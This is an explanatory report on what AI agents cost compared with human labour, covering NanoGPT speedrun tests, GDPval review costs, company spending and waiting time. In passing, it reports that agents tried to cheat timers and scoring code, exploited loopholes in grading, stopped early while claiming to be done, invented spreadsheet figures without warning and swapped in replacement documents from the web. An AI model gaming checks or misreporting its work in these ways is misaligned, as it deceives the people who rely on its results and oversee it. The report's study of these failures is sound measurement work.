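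The model makes three simplifications that probably matter, all of which Cunningham and Shetty acknowledge. It treats each apple as independent, so picking one never exposes another. It also leaves out people who use AI as a tool and the limited supply of chips for experiments.

They are also vague about how much human work an agent could replace as of March 2026, putting it at about a week of professional labour in one place and around a month in another, on what they call a very loose reading of the evidence. METR's next step was to measure this amount.

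### The NanoGPT test

METR chose the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Contestants use eight H100 chips to train a model with 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2, until it predicts unseen text to a fixed standard. Between May 2024 and April 2026 they set 82 records and cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. Some of their ideas have spread beyond the contest. Muon, a training method from the third record, is now used in much larger models, including Kimi K2.

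To estimate the cost of an improvement for the human curve, METR interviewed two contributors who had set 25 of the 82 records between them. They recalled spending 142 hours on six records that added up to a 9.8% speedup, or about 14 hours per 1%. Most of that time went into ideas that didn't work.

METR also had Claude Opus 4.6 read the code changes and discussion behind every record and estimate how long each would have taken an experienced engineer. Its estimates averaged about 10 hours per 1%. For the six records from the interviews, its total was too low by a factor of 1.58, so METR scaled the estimates up to about 16 hours per 1%. At $150 an hour, that is $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500.

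The two methods agree partly because METR corrected the second with data from the first, so the whole estimate depends heavily on what two people remembered about six records. The 95% interval for the correction runs from 1.07 to 2.62, which would put the price between about $1,600 and $3,900. The model's estimates for individual records were also poor. One contributor remembered spending 40 hours on reading and experiments for a record that the model estimated at around seven hours.

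Most of the errors that METR identifies make its estimate of the cost of human progress too low. The estimate leaves out research that contributors borrowed from others and the time of people who tried but never set a record. It also leaves out roughly 500 hours that one contributor reported spending over the year on thinking and chatting about ideas. That is about 28 hours for each of that person's 18 records, more than the average of 24 hours per record that the two contributors reported.

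### What the agents found

METR gave six models the code for record 78, from March 2026, whose training run takes about 86 seconds. Each model had one run of up to five days and $10,000, with 32 H100 chips for experiments. The scaffold prompted agents to continue, because they often declare that they have finished after little effort. METR also kept the timer and the scoring code out of their reach, after agents had tried to cheat in trial versions of the test.

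Training times vary by chance, so an agent that tries hundreds of variants will see some fast runs that mean nothing. METR re-ran each claimed improvement at least 40 times. Nothing was left of the gains by GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, whose expenditure horizons are therefore zero. The other four models had horizons of $600 to $3,300. These are the results for the two best:

| | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
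|---|---|---|
| Speedup after re-checking | about 1.5% | about 1% |
| Expenditure horizon | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| The same in human hours, at $150 | 22 | 15 |
| Share of the speedup worth merging | about 60% | about 50% |

Opus 4.8's horizon corresponds to about three days of a person's work, well short of the week or month Cunningham and Shetty had guessed. It also implies that the agent achieved about 1.3% with its first $3,300. The rest of its budget, up to $6,700, added only about 0.2%, which a human would achieve for $500.

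The speedrun's maintainer reviewed the agents' changes as though people had submitted them, to judge which were worth merging. He would accept about 70% of the ideas, but these accounted for a smaller share of the speedup. His favourite was GPT-5.5's rewrite of the code that feeds text to the chips, which saved about 0.4%. The agent found the bottleneck by studying step times in its own logs. Opus 4.8's best idea was to shorten the training schedule and give a larger part of it to the final stage, which saved 0.6 to 0.8%.

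The maintainer rejected changes that worked only because they were fitted to the exact target. GPT-5.5, for example, saved 0.5% by no longer updating a large part of the model once the model was almost at the target. He described the agents' work as "mostly fiddling with knobs" and thought it would be less useful for training other models. The changes he would merge give a speedup of about 0.9% from Opus 4.8 and 0.5% from GPT-5.5. People would charge about $2,250 and $1,250 for these speedups.

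By comparison, METR values all the human work on the speedrun at about $250,000. It concludes that agents working alone have had little effect on progress there.

### How much the horizons depend on the human price

Because the price of human progress is so uncertain, METR recalculated the horizons with a much lower and a much higher one.

| Assumed human cost of a 1% speedup | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
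|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

Varying the price of human labor tenfold changes Opus 4.8's horizon 120-fold. METR argues that the agent's gain at the crossing point should vary less than the horizon in dollars. It does in the top half of the price range, where Opus 4.8's gain changes only from 1.32% to 1.44%. At the lowest price, the human line rises so steeply that it overtakes the agent's almost immediately, when the agent has gained only 0.12%. The ranking of the two models also reverses at that price.

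The result might not hold if human labor is much cheaper than METR estimates. But most of the known omissions make human labor look cheaper than it is, so the true horizons are more likely to be above $3,300 and $2,300 than below. The $14,400 figure is partly an extrapolation, because it is well above METR's $10,000 limit for a run.

### What the bills included

METR counted the cost of experiments for the agents, where it made up 70 to 90% of what most of them spent, but left the contributors' computing out of the human price. This biases the comparison against the agents only slightly. The two contributors each used $3,000 to $4,000 of computing for all their records. If their combined 25 records averaged the same 1.6% speedup as the six in the interviews, the computing cost $150 to $200 per 1% speedup, and including it would raise the human price by 6 to 8%.

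Contributors kept their bills low by testing ideas on a single chip or a free online service, and renting eight chips only for the final runs. The agents had 32 chips available throughout and used them inefficiently. With a better scaffold, they could probably have made the same discoveries for much less money. But this would barely change Opus 4.8's expenditure horizon. A human would need only $3,750 to match everything it found, so its horizon would reach only $3,750 if the agent had cost nothing.

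Cheaper experiments would make more difference to the cost saving, which depends on how early in its run an agent makes its gains. They would also let an agent try more ideas for the same $10,000, though METR expects this to add little to the best speedup. But METR also found that the three strongest models were still gaining roughly the same amount from each doubling of their spending, into the thousands of dollars. This doesn't quite fit the hard ceiling in the apple-picking model.

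The starting point also affects the result. The speedrun's official history credits AI agents with helping on four of the records before number 78, so some of the easier improvements had already been made. However, a developer may have trained its model on this problem, which would make the agent perform better here than on new research. METR abandoned earlier runs that began from a November 2024 record because the models' output seemed to draw on later improvements from their training data. One model proposed applying "known speedrun improvements" and began with the idea behind record 14. No model's output showed signs of training on records after number 78.

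Finally, the test covers one problem, with one run per model. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* notes that it also leaves out Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which came out after the models METR used.

### Runs with newer models

These three models do appear in *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, which the AI company Prime Intellect published in August 2026. The company made 153 runs with 18 models on another track of the speedrun, where contestants can change only the training method and are scored on the number of training steps instead of the time. Each agent had eight H200 chips, no internet access, and a starting recipe that needed 3,290 steps. The human record was 2,600 steps.

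Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* lists each model's best run. Prime Intellect started at least three runs for most models and, after about a day, continued only the most promising one.

| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Final steps | Length of run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 8.7 days |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 2.9 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 6.1 days |
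| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 3.0 days |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 1.1 days |

After a day, Fable 5 had saved 280 steps, compared with 110 for Opus 4.8, the best model in METR's test. Fable 5 later closed 82% of the gap to the human record. Two runs of the same model typically differ by about 54 steps after a day, so the ranking of Fable 5 and Opus 5 at that point could be luck, but their lead over Opus 4.8 probably isn't. A 54-step difference is 1.6% of the starting number of steps, about as large as Opus 4.8's whole gain in METR's test. Results may not vary equally between runs on the two tracks, but a single run per model seems like weak evidence for ranking the models.

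Fable 5's progress slowed sharply, but it still saved another 284 steps over the following week or so, about 37 a day. Some of the later gains came from combining changes that had each made things worse on their own. The stronger agents also retried failed ideas after the recipe had changed, and removed old improvements that no longer helped. None of this would work in the apple-picking model, where each improvement is separate from the rest.

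Prime Intellect agrees with METR about originality, though. None of its runs produced a fundamentally new method, and nearly all the models found similar ideas. The better models ran more careful experiments and kept small gains until they could confirm them.

These results are hard to turn into an expenditure horizon because nobody has estimated what human progress costs on this track. Fable 5 cut the number of steps by 17%. At METR's figure of $2,500 per 1%, the same reduction would cost about $43,000 in human work. But the agent started from a fairly basic recipe, and METR found that 1% cost only about $200 in the early part of the speedrun, when contributors mostly borrowed known techniques. At that rate, the human work would cost $3,400. Fable 5's run used about 1,670 chip-hours, which would cost around $5,000 at $3 an hour, plus tokens. So Fable 5 was either far cheaper than people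 or more expensive, depending on which rate is right.

An agent can also beat the human record at a cost that no one would pay a human. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two weeks of runs in May with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Opus 4.7 cut training to 2,930 steps, 2% fewer than the human baseline of 2,990. The two agents used about 14,000 chip-hours of otherwise idle computing, which would cost $42,000 at the same $3 an hour. By August, the human record was 330 steps lower than Opus 4.7's.

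Other contests give mixed results. According to Prime Intellect, agents given about 2.7 days on eight chips in a benchmark by the company Intology made less than a tenth of the progress people had made on the speedrun in five months. The LessWrong post *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* compared Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on a different problem, training an image classifier to 94% accuracy as fast as possible on one chip. As its title indicates, Fable 5 came first both at the task and at exploiting loopholes in the rules, so agents' scores still need re-checking.

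### People who use agents

All these comparisons test people and agents separately, but most researchers now work with AI. METR's account of the expenditure horizon includes a third, hypothetical curve for a person helped by an agent. This curve should lie above the other two if people choose well when to use the agent. The Decoder notes that METR earlier found cases where people did worse with AI than without it, so the third curve needs measuring.

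METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours to speed up a fine-tuning script, a task much like one of the RE-Bench problems. METR randomly assigned them to work with either Fable 5 or Opus 4.6. The pilot compared a newer assistant with an older one and had no group working without AI.

The difference between an agent working alone and one assisting people could be large. In November 2026 METR assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It found that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed most of the increase to AI, with some uncertainty (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). Owen (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, concludes from early evidence from a test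 by Epoch AI that it can't yet. These findings are compatible, because an assistant can save researchers a lot of time without being able to replace them. An expenditure horizon of $3,300 is therefore weak evidence of how much time an agent saves as an assistant.

### When the agent wins at every budget

The expenditure horizon is finite only if the human curve eventually overtakes the agent's. If an agent does better at every budget, the horizon is infinite.

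The measure becomes unstable before that. Suppose an agent makes a 1% improvement almost for free and then costs $2,600 for each further 1%, while a human costs $2,500 per 1%. The human catches up once each has spent $65,000. If the agent's price falls to $2,510, the human catches up at about $630,000, and if it falls to $2,500, the human never does. A 4% price cut therefore raises the horizon from the cost of a few months' work to infinity, though the agent is hardly any more useful.

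METR suggests describing such an agent as one would a person, by the cost of a 1% improvement. Another option is to fix a target and compare what the agent and the person each cost to reach it, which is the cost ratio again. This ratio can still be used when the agent is far ahead, but it depends on the target. In the invented example with the $3,000 horizon, the agent costs 26% as much as a person for a 0.76% gain, 36% as much for 1%, and the same as a person for 1.2%. A single ratio is enough only if the agent is cheaper by the same factor at every score.

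Either approach still requires a human curve, which will be harder to get as agents improve. Four NanoGPT records credit an agent, and contributors may already be using AI for other work that is counted as human.

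## What agents cost on paid work once checking is counted

Ordinary paid work already has a human price, because people charge for it. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) compared humans and agents on 16 tasks in data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design, such as checking attendance records and designing a company's landing page. For each task, the researchers hired three qualified people on the freelance site Upwork, 48 in all, who could use any software they liked. Four agents attempted the same tasks: ChatGPT Agent, Manus, and the open-source OpenHands running on either GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4.

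The freelancers charged $24.79 per task on average. OpenHands cost $0.94 per task with GPT-4o (4% as much) and $2.39 with Claude Sonnet 4 (10% as much). On tasks that both humans and agents completed, the agents took 88.3% less time.

But the agents' success rates were 32.5 to 49.5% lower than the humans', and someone who only glanced at the finished files could miss some of the failures. One agent couldn't read the figures in scanned bills, so it made up plausible ones and put them in a spreadsheet with no warning. Another had trouble reading the company reports it had received and looked for replacements online.

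Suppose OpenHands with Claude Sonnet 4 succeeds 40% of the time. Each success then costs about $6 if checking is free. The agent stays cheaper than the freelancer only while checking an attempt costs less than about $7.50, which is 30% of the freelancer's price for the whole task. Finding invented numbers in a spreadsheet could easily cost that much. (The freelancers sometimes failed too, so the real limit is a little higher.)

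About a quarter of the freelancers' workflows involved AI tools, and these give some evidence of how long checking takes. People who used AI for a single step, such as collecting ideas for a logo, worked 24.3% faster than those without it. People who had AI do the whole task were 17.7% slower, partly because they spent time reviewing and debugging its work. Wang and colleagues suggest that these people may also have been less skilled at the task. The slowdown is weak evidence because it comes from only about three people, a quarter of the AI users in a sample of 48.

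### Review and rework in GDPval

OpenAI has measured what checking costs on longer jobs. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,320 tasks from experienced professionals in 44 occupations. The tasks call for work such as slide decks, spreadsheets and design files. For 220 of them, other experts in the same occupation compared the models' work with a professional's, both unlabeled.

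Each of those 220 tasks took a professional 404 minutes on average, worth $361 at the median wage for the occupation. Reviewing a model's work on a task took an expert 109 minutes, worth $86.

Call the cost of running the model *M*, the cost of a review *R* and the cost of having a human do the task *H*. The win rate *w* is how often the experts rated the model's work better than the professional's. Someone who tries the model once, reviews the result and redoes the task if it isn't good enough pays on average

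*M* + *R* + (1 − *w*)*H*

Trying up to *n* times before doing the task by hand costs

(*M* + *R*) · (1 − (1 − *w*)^*n*) / *w* + (1 − *w*)^*n* · *H*

As *n* grows, this approaches (*M* + *R*)/*w*, the cost per success with a paid check. The same formulas work for time. The table shows how many times cheaper each model was than a professional working alone. A figure below 1 means using the model cost more.

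| Model | Win rate | Before checking | One try | Repeated tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 5,172 | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 1,265 | 1.06 | 1.22 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 480 | 1.13 | 1.47 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 474 | 1.18 | 1.63 |

GPT-5's speed advantage shrinks in the same way. It was 90 times faster than the professional before checking was counted. With checking included, it was 1.12 times faster with one try and 1.39 times faster with repeated tries.

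These figures imply that running GPT-5 cost about 76 cents per task, less than 1% of the cost of a checked attempt. A cheaper model with the same win rate would save almost nothing. Since a checked attempt costs 24% as much as having a professional do the job, a model has to win at least 24% of the time to be worth trying. Even a model that always won would be only 4.2 times cheaper than the professional, because the user would still pay for the review. Saving more would require shorter or fewer reviews.

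### What counts as good enough

The results depend heavily on the standard the work has to meet. The formula counts a model as successful only if its work is better than a professional's, but many users would accept less. Other experts rated the work that had lost, and they most often found GPT-5's acceptable but weaker than the human's. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". If the user redid only the tasks with those ratings, at most 18% of all tasks would need redoing, and one try with GPT-5 would be about 2.4 times cheaper than the professional.

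The review time is probably too high as well, because the graders ranked at least two pieces of work, while a user would normally check only one. If a review cost half as much, GPT-5 would be 1.37 times cheaper with one try and 3.2 times cheaper with repeated tries.

Patwardhan and colleagues also left out the cost of reviewing the professional's work, although many employers review it. Adding the same $86 to the human price raises it from 1.63 times to about twice the cost of using GPT-5 with repeated tries.

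Other simplifications make the models look better than they are. The figures for repeated tries match a calculation in which GPT-5 has a 39% chance of success on every task. In METR's data, agents tended to fail the same tasks repeatedly, and if GPT-5 does the same here, many retries would only add the cost of another review. In practice, though, users can improve their instructions after a failure, and they get faster at reviewing.

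The formula also leaves out the damage from serious mistakes. Experts rated about 3% of GPT-5's losing work as catastrophic, which is just under 2% of all its work. One try with GPT-5 saves $54 on average. If reviewers caught none of the catastrophic mistakes, an average loss of $3,000 from each would cancel that saving.

Finally, the tasks came with unusually complete instructions, and GPT-5 did worse when the researchers cut the instructions to an average of 42% of their original length. The true saving from GPT-5 could be two or three times the published figure, but none of these corrections would bring it close to 474.

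### Newer models on real work

The GDPval cost figures stop at GPT-5. OpenAI reported no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra, according to an EconoTimes report on the model's test scores (2026). A newer model that won 80% of the time at GPT-5's price would be 2.3 times cheaper than a professional if given one try at each task, and 3.3 times cheaper if given repeated tries.

More recently, Epoch AI has tested models on work its staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average when marked by the standards Epoch applies to people. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models, including the two in the title, met Epoch's standard for an employee.

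The GDPval formula needs a win rate, so a score of 65% can't be used in it. Work that earns 65% of the marks might need a few corrections or a complete redo, and either way someone has to find out what is wrong with it. GPT-6 Astra can reportedly finish week-long tasks in METR's tests, but this long time horizon hasn't removed the need for review and rework.

In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) criticize GDPval for choosing occupations by their share of the economy. They argue that many tasks already aren't worth the price of Claude Fable 5.2, and that frontier models should be tested in the fields where they matter most. Their own benchmark has 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, law and biology.

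The GDPval formula supports their point about price, even though running GPT-5 cost only 76 cents. On an average task, each extra percentage point of win rate saves $3.61 in rework, so a model that costs $20 more per attempt needs a win rate about six points higher to break even. The cheapest of the 220 tasks is worth only $12.59, so no win rate would justify spending another $20 on it.

### Contractors and maintainers

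The price of human labor also depends on who would otherwise do the work. In METR's test on its own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. An agent that costs 3% as much as a contractor would therefore cost 15% to 54% as much as a maintainer at the same hourly rate, before counting any checking.

Kwa and colleagues also timed the checking, which took maintainers an average of 3.5 minutes per attempt and contractors 8. The table adds a maintainer's review to the agent's cost for the four issues that both groups attempted. The agent's cost is given in minutes of pay and is assumed to be 3% of the contractor's.

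| Issue | Maintainer | Contractor | Agent | Agent plus review, as a share of the maintainer's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error when saving a plot | 5 min | 81 min | 2.4 min | 119% |
| Half of an issue METR split in two | 5 min | 69 min | 2.1 min | 111% |
| Comments in ten files | 5 min | 93 min | 2.8 min | 126% |
| Change to a statistical method | 20 min | 113 min | 3.4 min | 34% |

On the three five-minute issues, the agent costs more than the maintainer even if it always succeeds. On the 20-minute issue, it is worth trying if it succeeds more than 34% of the time. The three models that METR tested, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, all scored zero on that issue. None of them finished adding the comments in 30 runs either, though a maintainer could do it in under five minutes.

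These results overstate the agent's relative cost in two ways. First, the 3.5-minute review time is an average, and easier issues were generally much quicker to review. With a one-minute review, fixing the plot error would cost 69% as much with the agent as with the maintainer. Second, a colleague would usually review the maintainer's code too. If both reviews take 3.5 minutes, the agent's fix costs 70% as much as the maintainer's. In both cases, the agent still has to succeed about 70% of the time to be worth trying. The 3% figure for the agent's run cost comes from METR's benchmark tasks, since the test didn't measure what the agents' runs cost.

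Having contractors do the reviews wouldn't help much. They took more than twice as long as maintainers, and their scores were less consistent, with a correlation of 50 to 60% between different contractors, compared with 88 to 91% between maintainers. So the checking falls to maintainers, who could have fixed the problem fastest themselves. If they are too busy to fix it, the realistic alternative to an agent may be a contractor, and the agent again looks cheap by comparison.

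### Long research tasks

On long research tasks, the agent's cost is often easier to find than the human's. In *Beyond Final Scores*, which has 36 tasks with time limits of 2 to 12 hours, an average run cost $16.50 with GPT-5.5 and $89.90 with Claude Opus 4.7. These estimates include no discount for cached text, so the real bills may have been lower. But they cover only tokens, not any chips used for experiments, which made up most of the cost in METR's NanoGPT test.

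An expert wrote a reference solution for each task, and the agents' scores measure how close they came to it. Comparing costs also requires the expert's hours or pay, which the scores don't include. If a solution took the expert one hour at METR's rate of $143.61 an hour, a run with Opus 4.7 would cost 63% as much as the expert, and a run with GPT-5.5 would cost 11% as much. If it took eight hours, the figures would be 8% and 1.4%.

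The costs are more useful for comparing agents with each other. Three runs with GPT-5.5 cost about $50, and the best of the three scored 0.772 on average. A single run with Opus 4.7 cost nearly twice as much and averaged 0.739. Running GPT-5.5 three times was therefore the better buy, provided the automatic scoring reliably identified the best run.

Of the 252 best solutions, 36 from each model, 16 exploited loopholes in the scoring. Eight of those came from GPT-5.5, more than a fifth of its best solutions. A user would need someone to read the best solution's code to catch this, and ten minutes of an engineer's time at METR's rate costs $24, more than a run with GPT-5.5.

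The runs date from June and July 2026, and costs like these go out of date quickly. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Sol matches GPT-6 Astra on that index at about 15% of the cost per task.

### What companies spend per employee

Much of the reporting on companies' AI bills uses data from Ramp, a company that manages business spending. *The most AI-obsessed companies spend $7,500 per employee per month* (Dina, 2026) gives Ramp's figures for the top 1% of firms and the median firm. *Ramp AI Index显示最积极采用AI的公司每月每位员工花费7500美元* (Huxiu, 2026) adds a figure for the top 10%, reports a sample of more than 70,000 American firms, and compares the spending with an average American software engineer's pay of about $16,000 a month.

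| Firms | AI spending per employee per month | Share of an engineer's pay |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | $7,500 | 47% |
| Top 10% | about $611 | 4% |
| Median | $11.38 | 0.07% |

Tunguz (2026), in *When AI Costs More Than the Engineer*, puts annual AI spending at $89,000 per engineer in the top 1% of software companies and $137 at the median. These numbers seem to be spending per employee, not per engineer, because they nearly match Ramp's monthly per-employee figures multiplied by 12 ($90,000 and $137). If engineers made up half the staff of a top-1% company and did all its AI spending, the company would spend about $180,000 per engineer, or 80% of the $224,000 that Tunguz gives as the full annual cost of a senior engineer.

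In a few places, AI already costs more than the staff. In *Bosses Are Blowing More Money on AI Agents*, Landymore (2026) quotes Bryan Catanzaro, a vice president at Nvidia, as saying that his team's computing costs were "far beyond the costs of the employees". But Catanzaro runs deep learning research, so those costs probably include training models as well as running agents. Landymore also cites a report that Uber's engineers had used up the company's 2026 AI budget by April.

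Tunguz's figure for Anthropic has the same problem. He estimates that the company spends 2.3 times its payroll on computing, but this includes training its models and running them, presumably for customers too. His inputs also don't fit together well. Spending $10 billion with 5,000 employees is $2 million per employee, so average pay would have to be about $870,000 to give a ratio of 2.3, while he puts it at "$500k+".

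AI bills also leave out the cost of checking, which is part of payroll. With one try at an average GDPval task, GPT-5 would add 76 cents to a company's AI bill, while review and rework would add about $306 in staff time.

A large bill is just as hard to interpret. The top firms spend $7,500 a month per employee. If agents did useful work at 3% of the human price, that would buy as much work as $250,000 of human pay, or the output of about 16 engineers. In GDPval, a review takes 27% as long as the task, so reviewing all that work would keep about four people busy full time. The firms have only one employee for every $7,500, so they can't be doing that much review. Some of the spending probably goes on failed attempts, on work nobody would have paid a person to do, or on AI features for customers. Automatic tests may also replace much of the human review.

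Many firms can't tell which of these explanations applies to them. Huxiu reports that most can't measure the business value of their AI spending, and The Star's *What are companies getting for all that AI spending?* (2026) describes "tokenomics", a new field concerned with measuring the return. *'Token discipline will not emerge through developer choice alone'* (Hale, 2026) reports that companies often don't know how much they spend on AI coding, and includes a forecast that this spending will exceed developers' salaries by 2028. Even then, agents could be cheaper than people for the same work. For example, an engineer who earns $16,000 a month and spends $20,000 a month on agents saves the firm money if together they replace three such engineers, but not if they replace only two.

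## How long agents take, and what waiting costs

Employers also pay for the time workers spend waiting for agents to finish. That cost depends on how long agents take, but evaluators publish much less about agents' speed than about their success rates.

METR reports that agents are typically several times faster than humans on tasks they complete, mainly because they take fewer actions. They often write a program in one go, where a person would revise it repeatedly, and they need to look up less. Many also write code much faster than people. METR doesn't publish exact times because they vary greatly with the company that runs the model and with the agent's setup. Wang and colleagues found that agents took 88.3% less time than people on freelance tasks, which makes them about 8.5 times as fast.

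Failures reduce this advantage. If each attempt takes a fifth of the human's time and half of the attempts fail, the agent is 2.5 times as fast as the human per success, rather than five times.

Running times range from seconds to days. On the coding benchmarks in *Not All AI Agents Are Equal* (2026), agents took 7 to 37 steps per task on average and finished in 21 to 95 seconds. On the long office-style tasks of OSWorld 2.0, GPT-6 Astra took about 40 minutes per task in OpenAI's simulations, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol took about 75. Astra also scored higher, 72.6% to Sol's 65.7%. METR's NanoGPT runs lasted up to five days.

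### The price of waiting

Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, estimated what this time costs a user. They ran eight models at several settings of reasoning effort, which controls how much a model thinks as it works, and then added the user's time to the model charges:

*C*_full = *C*_API + *w* · *N* / (3600 · *r*)

Here *C*_API is the charge for the model in dollars, *w* is the user's hourly wage, *N* is the number of tokens the model writes (including its reasoning), and *r* is the number of tokens it writes per second. Dividing by 3,600 converts seconds to hours. Sun and colleagues set the wage at $33.54, the American average across all occupations.

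On the SWE-Bench Pro tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol solved at every effort setting, model charges averaged $1.24 per task at the highest setting tested. Including the value of the user's time, about six minutes of waiting, raised the full cost to $4.62. Across the agent tasks, waiting made up 58 to 98% of the full cost, depending on the model and the setting.

The formula counts only the time the model spends writing, not the time spent in queues, reading input or running tools, so the real wait would be longer. But it assumes that the user does nothing else in the meantime. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that people often do other work while an agent runs, but they cite evidence that some users of coding agents sit idle and that switching between tasks has its own drawbacks.

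Agents may also not typically take six minutes to solve these problems from scratch. The software projects in this version of the benchmark came with their full history, which could include the correct fix. At the highest setting, GPT-5.6 Sol read the fix on 75% of the tasks.

### When to count it

Waiting costs money only when it keeps someone from working. If a programmer is using an agent to track down a fault in a live system and can't continue until it answers, the whole wait counts. If the same programmer starts the agent in the evening and reads the result the next morning, the wait costs nothing, and the run in the example costs $1.24 plus the review. Someone who sits idle for a third of the run loses a third of the $3.38, which brings the total to $2.37 before the review.

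If the user sits idle while the agent works, paying for that time can make the agent much more expensive relative to a human. Suppose an attempt costs 3% of what a human would charge, takes a fifth as long and has a 50% chance of success. The table shows the cost per success as a share of the human price. It excludes the cost of checking the agent's work and assumes that the person waiting earns the same hourly pay as the person who would otherwise do the task.

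| Agent | Nobody waits | Someone waits throughout |
|---|---|---|
| As described | 6% | 46% |
| Half the token price | 3% | 43% |
| Twice the speed | 6% | 26% |

When someone waits, speed therefore matters much more than the price of tokens. When nobody does, only the price of tokens matters.

Counting the cost of waiting can also change which way of running an agent is cheapest. Sun and colleagues compared always using the highest effort with starting at the lowest and retrying at the highest only after a failed check. On command-line tasks, starting at the lowest effort reduced GPT-5.6 Terra's model charges by only 4.8% but reduced the full cost, including waiting, by 19.5%. With the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna, it raised model charges by 8.2% but lowered the full cost by 5.1%. These comparisons assume that the check is reliable and free.

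### Where an agent's time goes

An agent's wall-clock time has three main parts, according to the formula in *Multi-Objective Scheduling of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Workflows in Cloud Computing* (2026): the delay before the model's first token, the time it takes to write the rest, and the time its tools take. The first delay occurs again at every step, so for an agent that takes *n* steps,

*T* = *n* · φ + *N* / *r* + Σ ℓᵢ · *k*ᵢ

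Here φ is the delay before the first token. The agent uses tool *i* a total of *k*ᵢ times, and each use takes ℓᵢ seconds. As before, *N* is the number of tokens written and *r* is the writing speed.

An agent that takes 30 steps, each with a two-second delay and a six-second tool call, and writes 25,000 tokens at 80 tokens per second would take about nine minutes. The delays add up to one minute, the tool calls to three, and the writing to a little over five. These speeds are realistic. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) measured Claude Sonnet 5 writing 84 tokens per second in an experiment. *TraceLab* (2026) recorded real coding sessions in which 253,391 tool calls by OpenAI's Codex took 418 hours, or about six seconds each.

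A model that writes faster may not finish sooner, because it may take more steps. Wiedmann and colleagues gave agents scientific tasks such as estimating the redshift of galaxies from images. The smallest of three Qwen models wrote 127 tokens per second and the largest wrote 70, but the smallest took only slightly more steps per minute (7.2 compared with 6.1). With a 20-minute limit, it took a median of 36 steps per run, compared with 24 for the largest.

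An agent that thinks less at each step can also need more steps. On tasks that GPT-5.6 Luna solved at every reasoning setting, Sun and colleagues found that the agent called the model 21.5 times per task with reasoning off and 5.4 times at low effort.

Running tools takes a large share of the time in most studies. *Rethinking AI Cloud Infrastructure for Agentic Serving Systems* (2026) puts it at 13 to 48%, depending on the tasks and the scaffold, plus up to 9% for the scaffold's own processing. In coding, much of this time goes to running tests, which took 73% of the time Claude Haiku spent on shell commands in *AgentCgroup* (2026). Starting the agent and its isolated workspace took 31 to 48% of the total time, though that share should shrink on longer tasks.

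A few slow tool calls can hold up the whole run. In web research tasks measured by *SPORK* (2026), half of the tool calls finished within 1.2 seconds, but one in twenty took 70 seconds or more. People can cause delays too. In TraceLab's data, about 19% of the time around tool calls was not spent running the tool, and the researchers suspect that some of it was spent waiting for someone to approve a command.

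### Why a tenfold faster model isn't a tenfold faster agent

Suppose an agent spends ten hours on a research task, five running the model and five running experiments. If the model ran ten times faster, its part would take half an hour, but the experiments would still take five hours. The whole task would take 5.5 hours, making the agent only about 1.8 times faster. Even an infinitely fast model would only halve the original time.

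If *q* is the share of time spent outside the model and the model becomes *s* times faster, the agent becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ( *q* + (1 − *q*)/*s* )

This is Amdahl's law, which computer engineers use to calculate the benefit of speeding up one part of a system. The next table applies it to measured shares, with *s* = 10.

| Work | Time outside the model | Gain from a tenfold faster model | Source of the share |
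|---|---|---|---|
| Requests to simulated business databases | 16% | 4.1 times | *SPORK* |
| Web research | 37% | 2.3 times | *SPORK* |
| Coding, tools only | 39% | 2.2 times | *Not All AI Agents Are Equal* |
| Coding, tools and start-up | 55 to 60% | 1.6 to 1.7 times | *AgentCgroup* |
| Scientific tasks with Claude Sonnet 5 | 73% | 1.3 times | Wiedmann and colleagues |

The estimated gains are probably somewhat too high, because they are based on everything except tools and start-up becoming ten times faster, including the delay before the first token.

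These shares come mostly from tasks that last minutes. AI research could depend even more on experiments, because testing an idea often means training a model, which can take from a minute or two to weeks. A more capable model could save some of that time by choosing better experiments and needing fewer of them, but making the same model write faster would not.

### Dividing the work among agents

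Running many agents at once saves a lot of time when their tasks are independent. METR evaluates a model with about 1,000 runs, which it says should in theory take only about a day. In practice, the evaluation takes at least one to two weeks, because the software breaks, some tasks need fixing, and people have to review runs in which the agent may have cheated.

A single long task is harder to divide. METR's typical example is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. Within a run, most steps also depend on the one before. *SPORK* reports that only 15 to 25% of tool calls on two benchmarks could run at the same time as the previous call. If a fifth of calls overlapped completely and all calls took the same amount of time, an agent that spends 37% of its time on tools would finish about 7% sooner.

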